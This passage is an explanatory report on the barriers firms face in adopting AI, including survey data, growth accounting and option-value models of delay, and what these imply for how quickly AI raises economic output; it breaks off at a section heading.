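# What firms' barriers to adopting AI imply for the speed of its economic impact

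## The question and the terms it needs

An adoption barrier is anything that stops or delays a firm from using artificial intelligence (AI) for work that the technology could already do. Firms that hold back mention the cost of the tools, doubts about the return, legal risk and the trouble of reorganizing work around AI. Economists and forecasters study these barriers largely to judge how soon AI might change the output of whole economies, which could take a few years or, as with electricity, decades.

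The best-known measure of what AI systems can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that the system should have a 50% chance of completing. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the horizon on software tasks was about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for the version that followed ten weeks later. The second figure is rough, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since warned that its tasks give no reliable readings above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities AI research needs are improving rapidly and also getting harder to measure.

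Most firms report little benefit from AI so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Some 69% of the firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. The survey predates the strongest current models, but executives and consultants told Peck much the same in November for *AI's anti-change agents* (2026). They said that individual workers report gains, but that these don't appear in the company's results. One executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought. Software engineering is the exception, since few people doubt that AI has changed the work there.

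One of the two main answers to what happens next is the "normal technology" view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A more capable model affects society through a long chain of causes, many of which (habits, organizations, laws) lie outside the technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they therefore expect the impact to be slow and gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They still expect it to be profound in the end, and they compare AI with electricity.

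The other answer is that today's barriers mostly reflect the shortcomings of today's systems. A firm now has to reorganize its work around a tool that needs constant supervision. It would have to change much less for a drop-in worker, a hypothetical AI that a firm could take on like a remote employee. Software also reaches customers almost at once through the cloud. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, allows that sufficiently capable systems might help deploy themselves. If this answer is right, the wait shrinks as AI becomes more capable, and past technologies are a poor guide to how long it will last.

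### From capability to measured output

Much of the disagreement arises because people look at different steps between a laboratory result and a growth figure. For a firm, there are five steps: capability, deployment, adoption, depth of use and measured output. For example, a wholesaler might have 400 employees, ten of them clerks who process suppliers' invoices, and an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) could do much of the clerks' work.

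Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it. In this case, a model correctly reads invoices, matches them with purchase orders and delivery notes, and picks the right ledger accounts on a few thousand sample documents. Researchers dispute how well such tests predict performance in real work. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour time horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. First, the times people take to finish its test tasks resemble those of a new hire who lacks context, rather than an experienced employee. Second, the tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Third, they are less messy than most paid work, which involves other people and has no automatic score.

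Recent tests against real work also suggest that some of what looks like slow adoption may be a lack of usable AI capability. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two that lead the group's capability index, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard the group sets for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that AI could complete inside two AI companies with estimates derived from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the length OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to convert one index into another to get these ratios, so their size is less reliable than their direction.

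Deployment happens when an accounting-software company builds the model into a product, with user accounts, an audit trail and a link to the bank. This step has become very quick, but deployment is weak evidence of use. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of its users turned to them on any given day.

Adoption begins when the wholesaler puts the agent to work. Before that, someone has to clean up the supplier records, connect a twenty-year-old stock system, train the clerks and settle who bears the loss if the agent pays a forged invoice. These are integration costs, and the subscription price does not include them. Many firms of this size are still at an early stage. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 22% of respondents from organizations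 with revenues of $1 billion or less said they were scaling up AI agents, against 40% from larger ones.

Depth is how many tasks and hours the use of AI covers. In its first year the agent might only draft entries for the twenty largest suppliers, with a clerk checking every entry. Any survey would already count the wholesaler as an adopter. It may be years before the agent posts routine invoices unattended and the clerks handle only disputes. Medicine has the same gap between breadth and depth. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but that figure includes the transcription of dictated notes. About 12% of the doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

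Measured output comes last. Suppose the agent eventually saves the work of three clerks. The wholesaler sells no more goods than before, so its output stays the same. If the three clerks remain and fill their time with tasks that no customer pays for, its productivity stays the same too. Output per worker rises only when they leave or move to work that brings in sales, and then by about 0.8%, because 397 people now do what 400 did. Replacing all ten clerks would raise it by 2.6%. Invoices are a small part of wholesaling, so a visible effect on the firm needs deep use across many tasks.

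An executive at this firm could truthfully report for years that it uses AI and has seen no effect on productivity. The nine-in-ten finding is therefore compatible with both answers. It shows that the chain is incomplete at most firms, but not which link is causing the delay or how long the delay will last.

### A higher level or a higher growth rate

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and its growth rate, after inflation, is the usual measure of economic speed. Economists divide that growth among its sources:

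growth of output = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labor

Here α is capital's share of national income, roughly a third in textbook examples. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labor and capital combined. It rises when an economy produces more with the same people and machines. If capital grows 2% a year, hours worked 0.5% and TFP 1%, output grows 2%. The wholesaler's agent would raise output mainly through TFP. The data centers that run it add to capital, so an AI investment boom can lift GDP before any customer has become more productive.

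A gain in TFP can be a one-time rise in the level of output or a lasting rise in its growth rate. Automating invoices lowers a firm's costs once, after which the firm grows at the same rate as before from a slightly higher base. A lasting rise in the growth rate needs a continuing source of new gains, such as AI that speeds up research.

Adoption lags strongly affect how a level gain appears in growth figures. Suppose an economy grows 2% a year and AI will eventually raise its output by 10%, once. If firms take thirty years to collect the gain, growth is about 2.3% a year, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary good spell. If they take ten years, growth is 3%, and if they take two, it is 7%. In each case, growth then returns to 2%. A permanent rise in growth from 2% to 3% would also leave output about 10% higher after a decade, so GDP figures alone could not distinguish it from the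 ten-year level gain during that decade. After thirty years, the economy with permanently higher growth would be 34% ahead of its old path.

Published estimates mix levels and growth rates. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects several. In a projection made with the Wharton Budget Model, AI raises US GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and by 3.7% by 2075. Both are levels, and in the long run they amount to less than 0.04 percentage points of extra growth a year. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 points a year to TFP growth in the near term. OECD economists estimate that it will add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labor productivity growth over a decade in the countries most exposed to AI. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by a total of 1.4% over three years, or just under half a point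 a year.

A survey by Karger and colleagues helps define "slow" and "fast". Official and private forecasters expect the US economy to grow about 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The median respondent in each of the survey's five groups, which ranged from academic economists to the general public, expected 2.5%. The survey also asked about a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. For that scenario, economists forecast annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, and the experts as a whole forecast around 4%. The term "explosive" comes from a separate literature. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often define transformative AI by a tenfold acceleration of growth, or about 30% a year for the world economy.

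| Pace | Annual growth | Time for output to double | Lag from capability to broad productive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Up to about 2.5% (United States) | 28 years or more | Two decades or more |
| Fast | About 3.5% or more (United States) | 20 years or less | Under ten years |
| Explosive | About 30% (world) | Under three years | Not fixed: it could start late |

The lag in the slow case is based on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first installations. Growth of around 3% would fall between slow and fast. The gap between fast and explosive is much larger than the one between slow and fast, so evidence that AI will exceed the normal technology forecast falls far short of supporting a forecast of 30% growth.

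### Three questions, and what a barrier does to each

Forecasts about AI often fail to distinguish between when AI can do the work, when firms use it for that work, and when the economy grows faster as a result. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. Both could be right. Adoption barriers directly affect when a firm uses AI. They affect when AI becomes capable of the work only indirectly, for instance through the revenue that pays for AI research, and economic growth depends on many other things too.

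The distinction matters because experts disagree mostly about the later steps. Karger and colleagues found that differences between experts' long-run forecasts came more from their beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from their beliefs about how fast AI would progress. These are opinions and could all be wrong, but they suggest that another impressive model will not settle the disagreement.

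A barrier can delay an effect, cap it, or do neither. The wholesaler's old stock system causes a delay. The firm will replace it in three years, and the agent will then produce as large a gain as it would have without the wait. A cap limits the size of the gain for as long as it remains in place. If disputes with suppliers take up half the clerks' hours and only a person can settle them, even a perfect agent can at most double the number of invoices each clerk processes. A law that required a human signature on every payment would also cap the gain.

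Some barriers that firms sincerely report make no difference to the total delay. A legal review that takes one year adds no delay if the firm must wait three years for its new stock system anyway. If the wholesaler never adopts the agent but loses its customers to a rival that does, the barrier has hurt the wholesaler, but the economy still gets most of the gain. The number of firms that name a barrier is therefore a poor measure of how much delay it causes.

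A delay can also be hard to tell from a cap while it lasts. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernizing are plain. Someone forecasting the next ten years can treat a fifteen-year delay as a cap. Over fifty years the difference is large, because only the delayed gain eventually arrives in full.

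## How far firms use AI and what they say holds them back

The best source on the share of American firms that use AI is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, as Allen argues in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a note for the Federal Reserve. The survey samples about 1.2 million employers outside farming. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the Bureau splits them into six panels and sends each panel a nine-minute questionnaire every twelve weeks for a year. The Bureau publishes new results every two weeks.

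From 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, the Bureau added questions about which parts of a business use AI, for what tasks, and with what effect on staff. About 117,000 businesses replied, roughly one in ten of those it approached. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyze the replies in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* and find that 18% of firms had used AI in some business function during the previous two weeks. The figure was 32% when firms were weighted by their number of employees.

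Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions covered by the questionnaire. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of AI-using firms), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while production, sourcing and distribution were the least common. Two-thirds of AI-using firms said AI helped their workers with tasks but neither replaced any tasks nor created new ones. Among firms where AI had replaced tasks, 71% said it had replaced only a small number.

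Few firms reported any effect on jobs. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, compares the answers from the two times the Bureau asked about this. In the winter of 2023–24, 94.6% reported that AI had not changed their employment. Two years later, when many more firms used AI, 95.7% reported no change. The rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

AI use varies widely by firm size and sector. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) averages the six latest surveys and calculates an October 2026 rate of 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, 21.1% among those with five to nine, and 23.3% among the smallest. In early May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the rate was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail.

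The share of firms using AI has risen, but changes in the survey's wording interrupt the trend. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", and the share of firms answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%. The Bureau then began to ask about "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17.3%. That jump was due almost entirely to the broader question. On the new wording, the share rose to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied.

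Later that month, after an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" and added a note that the term used to be AI. The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%, close enough to the earlier one that the new term probably didn't confuse many people. About one in four American firms was therefore using AI at the start of November 2026, up from roughly one in six a year before.

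### Why other surveys find far more users

The 69% that Yotzov and colleagues found dates from the same winter as the Bureau's 18%. Their survey combines panels run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. Most respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. The share of firms using AI was 59% in Australia, 65% in Germany, 71% in Britain and 78% in the United States, so the gap to explain for American firms is between 18% and 78%.

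Allen attributes most of the gap between the 18% and 78% figures to the kinds of firm each survey counts. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but provide only 27% of the jobs. Firms with 250 or more make up under 1% of firms but provide 56% of the jobs. Every firm counts equally in the Bureau's 18%, while large employers count for more in the 78%. Suppose a town has nine shops with four workers each, none of which uses AI, and one company with 400 workers that does. Then 10% of the town's firms use AI, but 92% of its workers are employed by a firm that uses it.

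Weighting can't be the main explanation, though, because the Bureau's employment-weighted figure is 32%, which closes only 14 percentage points of the 60-point gap. Most of the gap must come from the questions and from the people who answer them. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list of technologies, from text generation to robots, and counted the firm as a user if they ticked even one. A list like this helps people remember what their firm uses. The Bureau asks one question about the past two weeks, and Allen suggests that some respondents may still take it to mean substantial use, as the older wording implied.

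If a sales manager at the wholesaler with 400 employees had a chatbot polish a letter last month, the finance chief could truthfully tick "text generation" while whoever fills in the Census form answers no, also truthfully. About one in ten Census respondents say they don't know. Senior managers are better informed but may feel some pressure to report that their firm uses AI.

So both figures can be right. Allen treats the executives' answers as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI at work, and the Census figure as the best estimate of how many businesses have adopted it.

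In the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of American adults, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses pay for AI, but its data cover customers of Ramp, a company that handles business payments. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites the Ramp figure alongside McKinsey's survey, in which more than a third of respondents work at organizations with revenues above $1 billion.

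| Measure | Whom it counts | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, by firm | US employers, all counted equally | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% (winter 2025–26), 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) |
| Census Bureau, by employment | US employers, weighted by workforce | The same | 32% (winter 2025–26) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers | Generative AI used for the job | 41% (November 2025) |
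| Ramp | US businesses in its payment data | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% (September 2026) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | US firms, through their executives | Any AI technology on a list | 78% (November 2025) |
| McKinsey | Respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% (May–June 2026) |

By the broadest definitions, little adoption is left to come. The executive survey has since grown to seven countries, and *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) reports its May to July 2026 wave. On net, only another 4% of firms expected to start using AI within three years. A much larger effect on these firms would have to come mostly from deeper use.

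### The reasons firms give for holding back

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed breakdown of firms' reasons for not investing in AI. It draws on a survey of finance chiefs that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, and covers nearly 750 American firms that answered between November 2025 and January 2026. About 300 of them had not invested in AI in 2025. These firms could choose several reasons and chose two on average.

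| Kind of barrier | Reasons, with the share of non-investing firms that chose each |
|---|---|
| Cost | Too expensive (18%) |
| Uncertain return | Unsure what AI can do (33%), unimpressed by it (7%) |
| Skills and data | Untrained workforce (36%), no data (11%) |
| Reliability | Technology too immature (42%), bias (14%) |
| Law | Privacy (36%), restrictions (4%) |
| Not applicable to us | No application in the industry (21%) |

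The grouping involves some judgment. A firm worried about privacy may fear a lawsuit or a leak of its trade secrets. "Immature" could mean that AI makes too many mistakes or isn't yet worth the trouble.

Fewer than one in five of these firms said expense held them back. A small firm can start cheaply, since more than half of the small firms in the survey planned to spend $20,000 or less on AI in 2026. But a firm that hasn't started may not yet know what integration will cost.

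Doubts about the technology itself are more common, which supports the view that better AI will remove the barriers. If 42% of the firms held back because AI was immature, a more reliable model should lead some of them to adopt it even if they change nothing else. But an untrained workforce is almost as common a reason, and a better model could reduce the need for training only if it were much easier to use or did the work without people.

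According to their finance chiefs, about 59% of the firms had invested in AI in 2025, and 85% expected to spend something on it in 2026. The definition of investment differed slightly between the two years, but even so, most firms that had not yet invested planned to start within a year. The barriers in the table therefore seem to delay the first purchase by about a year for many firms. They may delay deeper use for much longer, since the typical small firm planned to spend only $12,500.

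The share of firms that see no use for AI is probably higher in the economy as a whole than in this survey. The median firm surveyed had 118 employees, whereas 57% of all American firms have fewer than five, and many of those are in trades where AI has few uses so far.

The reasons firms give for not adopting AI are imperfect evidence of what delays them. A respondent can tick "privacy" without having looked into it. A firm that has never tried AI can only guess at the difficulties, while one that tried it and got stuck probably counts as an adopter and so isn't asked about barriers. Some evidence suggests that the reasons firms give for *using* AI are also a poor guide to its effects. TechInformed describes a July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, which compares firms' motives from 2016–2018 with later industry-level data. Industries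 whose firms wanted AI to automate labor showed no significant relative decline in labor's contribution to output growth.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed American workers four times between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they performed, and which of those they used generative AI for. Two in five tasks had adoption rates above 20%, but no task exceeded 70%. So people who do much the same work, with much the same AI on the market, often differ in whether they use it.

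The technical limits of AI can't fully explain such differences. Bick and colleagues also compared adoption with "exposure scores", which predict how much AI could affect each kind of work. Depending on the score used, these explained 7% to 44% of the variation in adoption across tasks. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted, perhaps because of data privacy rules, compliance or modest technical skills. Workers with a lot of autonomy used it more.

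In the same survey, people who had used generative AI for longer used it for more of their tasks, and those whose jobs included a task well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks too. Bick and colleagues think workers may make a one-time effort to learn the tool for one obvious purpose and then apply it elsewhere. If they are right, some of today's shallow use will deepen with time. But the pattern could also arise because people who like new tools start early and use them for more tasks.

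### Predicted and actual uptake

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months, and their answers can be compared with later use. According to TechInformed's account of the Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, businesses at first overestimated how fast use would grow. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by over 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. For a period after that, use grew faster than they expected. By late 2025 the forecasts were close. Over 20% of businesses then expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026.

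Firms' latest forecast of their AI use was too low. In spring 2026, Bonney and colleagues reported expected use of about 22% by the fall, but actual use in early October was 24.6%. Earlier in the year, firms in finance and in professional services had also underestimated how much their AI use would grow. The think tank EIG noted that expected use began to rise in August 2024, about six months before actual use did. Firms' plans are therefore a decent guide to how many of them will use AI six months later.

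Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, about five times the 0.29% gain they reported for the previous three. In the survey, 60% expected no effect, 25% a gain of less than 5%, and 12% a larger one. American executives were the most optimistic, with an average forecast of 2.3%.

Yotzov and colleagues show that the executives' forecasts of their own sales and employment a year ahead match the results well. But managers have watched sales and employment for decades, and their forecasts about AI may be less reliable. Those forecasts look three years ahead, so they can't be checked until the winter of 2028–29, and they have already changed. British executives expected a gain of 1.5% in early 2025 and, less than a year later, one of 1.9%.

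### Hours of use, time saved and national productivity

Most people still use AI lightly. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week in the winter of 2025–26, and 28% did not use it at all. American employees in a parallel survey averaged about 1.8 hours. In November 2025, 35% of American workers had used generative AI for their jobs in the previous week, but 12% had used it every day. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that only about a quarter of people who used it at work or at home in 2026 did so daily.

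Hours of use put a rough limit on how much AI assistants can add to output. If AI doubled a worker's speed during those 1.8 hours, the worker would do an extra 1.8 hours' worth of work, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If it made the worker a quarter faster, the gain would be about 1.1%. The limit does not apply to agents that work unattended, because an agent can run all night after a person spends five minutes giving it a job. For such systems, hours of human use will become an increasingly poor measure of depth.

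The time workers save with AI does not automatically become output. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Alex Imas, 2026) summarizes a Danish study in which Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records. At firms that provided chatbots and training, 93% of workers had used AI at work, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, the researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks. The study covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and today's agents may well have larger effects.

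People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 METR experiment, which Imas also describes, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The sample was small and the tools have improved enormously since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. The programmers' misjudgment is a better reason for caution, because most surveys of time saved rely on people's own estimates.

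Finance chiefs' answers show a similar gap. Baslandze and colleagues asked them directly how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, and the average answer was 1.8%. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracting the employment change from the revenue change gave a gain of only 0.6%. For 2026, the finance chiefs expected a gain of 3.0% when asked directly, while their expected changes in revenue and employment implied 1.8%.

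Baslandze and colleagues suggest that gains from AI take about a year to reach a firm's sales, since the 1.8% gain that finance chiefs perceived in 2025 matches the gain they expect in revenue in 2026. This would fit a productivity J-curve, in which measured gains trail the investment. Another explanation is that managers overrate what AI has done for them and then expect revenue to reflect it later. Actual revenues for 2026 will help show which explanation is right.

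National statistics are only slightly clearer. In figures available by March 2026, US labor productivity had grown 2.8% over the latest year, compared with an average of 2.2% a year over the latest six years. Imas reads the acceleration as a sign of AI, and reports that the economists Jason Furman and Erik Brynjolfsson do too. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a project Brynjolfsson directs, found no break in TFP growth as of May 2026.

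Both findings can be true, because new data centers add to capital, which raises labor productivity but not TFP. Productivity growth also varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. The surveys of firms don't establish how much of the extra 0.6 points is due to AI, because two careful surveys of senior managers, taken within weeks of each other, differ by a factor of six. The executives' reported gain of 0.29% over three years comes to about 0.1 points a year, which would account for a sixth of the extra growth. The finance chiefs' 0.6%, which stays the same when Baslandze and colleagues weight their sample to resemble the economy, would account for all of it.

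The Stanford lab also tracks twelve indicators of explosive growth. In May, seven showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two is capital's share of national income, which was already rising long before ChatGPT, so it is weaker evidence than its "strong" label suggests.

### From past uptake to future speed

In the Census series, the share of firms using AI rose by 7.3 points in just under eleven months, or about 8 points a year. If it kept rising at that rate from 25%, half of American firms would use AI by late 2029. Large firms would get there by about the middle of 2027, since their share rose from around 30% to around 40% between February and October 2026. These are rough estimates, because new technologies seldom spread at a constant rate. Even if adoption rose much faster, the series would only measure how many firms use AI for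 something.

Data on how deeply firms use AI cover a much shorter period. The count of business functions using AI comes from a single winter, and task-level data on workers go back only to August 2025, so neither is enough to establish a reliable trend. Extrapolating would also assume that firms keep adopting the same sort of product. If a drop-in AI worker became available, a firm's experience of training its clerks to use a chatbot might be a very poor guide to how quickly it would adopt one.

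Surveying firms repeatedly about why they hold back could make their answers more informative. If fewer firms called AI immature as models improved, and firms then spread it quickly across their business, that would suggest the barriers come mainly from the shortcomings of current systems. If fewer firms made that complaint but most users still applied AI in three or fewer functions, the delay would more likely come from the firms themselves.

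## How costs and uncertain returns delay adoption

Much of what a firm spends to adopt AI can't be recovered if the project fails. Suppose the wholesaler with 400 employees wants AI agents to run its whole back office, from ordering stock to answering customers. It could cancel the agents' subscription in any month, but it couldn't recover most of its integration costs, because no other company would pay for its cleaned-up records. Economists call such spending a sunk cost, and it makes adopting AI in depth a partly irreversible investment.

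The return on AI is also hard to predict because the possible outcomes differ widely. In a McKinsey survey published in November 2025, one of several collected in a Belfer Center paper, 39% of companies said AI had raised their operating profit, usually by a small amount. In a Deloitte survey two months later, 40% said it had cut costs and 20% said it had increased revenue.

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) showed that the common rule of investing whenever the expected return exceeds the cost fails when an investor can't undo an investment but can postpone it. For example, a government planning a canal through the Everglades can still build it next year if it waits, but it can't restore the wetlands after building. The option value of waiting is what the investor gains by keeping that choice open until it knows more. This value would be zero if the investor could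 always recover its cost.

### Why a profitable project can wait

Suppose integration would cost the wholesaler $1.0 million, and the agents' total return is equally likely to be worth $4.0 million or $0.5 million. After a year the firm will know which, because it will have seen how similar firms fared. Its discount rate is 10%, so a dollar next year is worth about 91 cents today.

- Adopting now is worth ½ × $4.0m + ½ × $0.5m − $1.0m = $1.25m.
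- Waiting a year, and then adopting only if the return is high, is worth ½ × ($4.0m − $1.0m) ÷ 1.10 = $1.36m.

Adopting now is profitable, but the firm does better by waiting a year. Waiting delays the good outcome, which costs the firm about $0.14 million on average, but it also removes a 50% chance of losing $0.5 million, which is worth $0.25 million. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) gives a similar example, in which a factory is worth $300 if the firm builds it now and $386 if the firm first waits a year to see whether prices rise.

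Small changes to the wholesaler's circumstances can reverse the decision:

| Case | Adopt now ($m) | Wait a year ($m) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.25 | 1.36 | Wait |
| The return is certain to be $2.25m | 1.25 | 1.14 | Adopt now |
| Both possible returns double | 3.50 | 3.18 | Adopt now |
| The integration cost halves today | 1.75 | 1.59 | Adopt now |
| The integration cost halves, but only next year | 1.25 | 1.59 | Wait |
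| Rivals take 10% of the return if the firm waits | 1.25 | 1.18 | Adopt now |

If the return were certain, the wholesaler would have no reason to wait, even with the same cost and average return as in the starting case. With an uncertain return, at any integration cost between about $0.79 million and $2.25 million, it would profit from adopting now but would do better to wait. A firm that names cost as its barrier may therefore be delaying because it is unsure of the return.

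McDonald and Siegel worked out a general rule for an investor who can wait as long as it likes while the value of the project drifts up and down. The investor should go ahead once the benefits reach b/(b − 1) times the cost, where b is the positive solution of

½ v b(b − 1) + g b = r

Here v is the yearly variance of the growth in benefits, g is their expected growth rate and r is the discount rate. If v is 0.02, g is zero and r is 2%, then b is 2, and the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. The multiple rises with uncertainty and falls with the discount rate.

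There is some evidence that firms behave this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* finds that the theory explains both the size and the timing of Canadian copper mines' investments in new capacity well. Mines are an easy case, though, because their owners can see immediately when the price of copper changes, whereas a wholesaler has no public price to help it judge the value of an AI agent.

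The example also assumes that the firm learns about the return by waiting. If it could discover the return only by using the agents itself, it would learn nothing from waiting a year, and the delay would cut the project's value to $1.14 million. It would also learn nothing if every wholesaler waited to see how the others fared.

### Better AI and the expectation of better AI

In the table, either doubling the returns or halving the cost today leads the firm to adopt at once, because even the worse outcome then covers the integration cost and the firm has no loss to avoid by waiting. Better AI shortens the wait when it makes failure less expensive or less likely.

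Expecting better AI, however, can lead firms to delay adoption. If the wholesaler believes that integration will cost half as much next year, the advantage of waiting grows from $0.11 million to $0.34 million. Rapid progress can therefore both encourage and delay adoption, since each new model makes adoption more attractive but also gives firms reason to expect another.

But firms shouldn't wait forever. Suppose the return is a certain $2.25 million and the integration cost halves every year. In today's money, adopting is worth $1.25 million now, $1.59 million in a year, $1.65 million in two years and $1.60 million in three. The firm should adopt after two years even though the cost is still falling, because the next saving is too small to justify another year without the agents. In this example, falling integration costs alone justify a delay of a few years at most, far short of the decades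 that the slow view requires.

Rising returns can justify a longer delay if early adopters miss out on the improvement. In McDonald and Siegel's formula, raising the expected growth of benefits from zero to 1% a year increases the required multiple from 2 to about 3.4. The effect is this large partly because the example uses such a low discount rate.

How much early adopters miss is central to a model by Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*. A firm in the model can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. Faster progress makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying now if

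p > ρ(1 + d/k)

Here p is the probability that the firm will adopt after waiting, and ρ is the share of later progress that a system installed today would capture. The firm's own skill at using AI is k, and d is the skill it would gain by running the system. For the wholesaler in the starting case, p is 0.5. If running the agents would make it 20% more skilled, faster progress favors waiting as long as today's system would capture less than about 42% of that progress.

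A firm that rents a model through the cloud may get nearly all of the improvement by switching to the next version, but one that has built elaborate checks around an old model's particular mistakes may get much less. Tewari, a venture investor, leaves competition between firms out of the economic model, so it probably overstates how long firms should wait. It would take little competition to change the wholesaler's decision. The last row of the table shows that it should adopt now if a year's delay would cost it more than about 6% of the return.

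Tewari cites a 2026 study by Gandhi and colleagues as evidence that uncertainty about AI already affects investment. Firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI reduced their investment after a popular AI assistant came out in late 2022, and Gandhi and colleagues attribute this partly to the option to wait before investing. But these firms might also have invested less because they expected AI to shrink their business.

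### Cheap and reversible ways to start

Few firms have to risk a million dollars to start using AI. The median firm that Baslandze and colleagues surveyed planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. In a follow-up with 183 finance chiefs, small firms expected to put 64% of their AI spending into subscriptions, services and training, and only 7% into hardware. For large firms, the shares were 55% and 13%. Firms can cancel a subscription if it doesn't pay off, though they can't recover what they spent on training.

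The option value of waiting can't explain much delay in buying something so cheap and easy to give up. The value of waiting matters more for industrial AI, such as cameras that inspect products or robots that adjust to what they see. When the Census Bureau asked American plant managers about AI in 2021, about 43% named cost as a barrier, compared with 18% of the non-investing firms in the finance chiefs' survey. The two surveys covered different firms and technologies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

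A pilot is another cheap way to start. Suppose the wholesaler could spend $50,000 on a three-month pilot that revealed whether the return would be high or low. Running the pilot and adopting only if the return was high would be worth $1.41 million, more than adopting now or waiting a year. The firm would gain from the pilot as long as it cost less than about $100,000. The pilot would delay adoption by three months instead of a year.

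But the trial has to be informative. If the wholesaler tested the agents only on its twenty largest suppliers, whose invoices are tidy, it might learn little about the other several hundred. In Tewari's model, a pilot builds skills that the firm can use later, and it is better than waiting only when those skills are worth more than the pilot costs. In McKinsey's November 2025 survey, most companies were still experimenting or running pilots. They may have been sensibly cautious, or their pilots may not have helped them decide whether to go further.

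Subscriptions and pilots give firms less reason to delay trying AI. They do less to help a firm that wants to reorganize its work, because most of the sunk costs come from reorganizing. This may partly explain why many firms use AI but few use it deeply.

### The productivity J-curve

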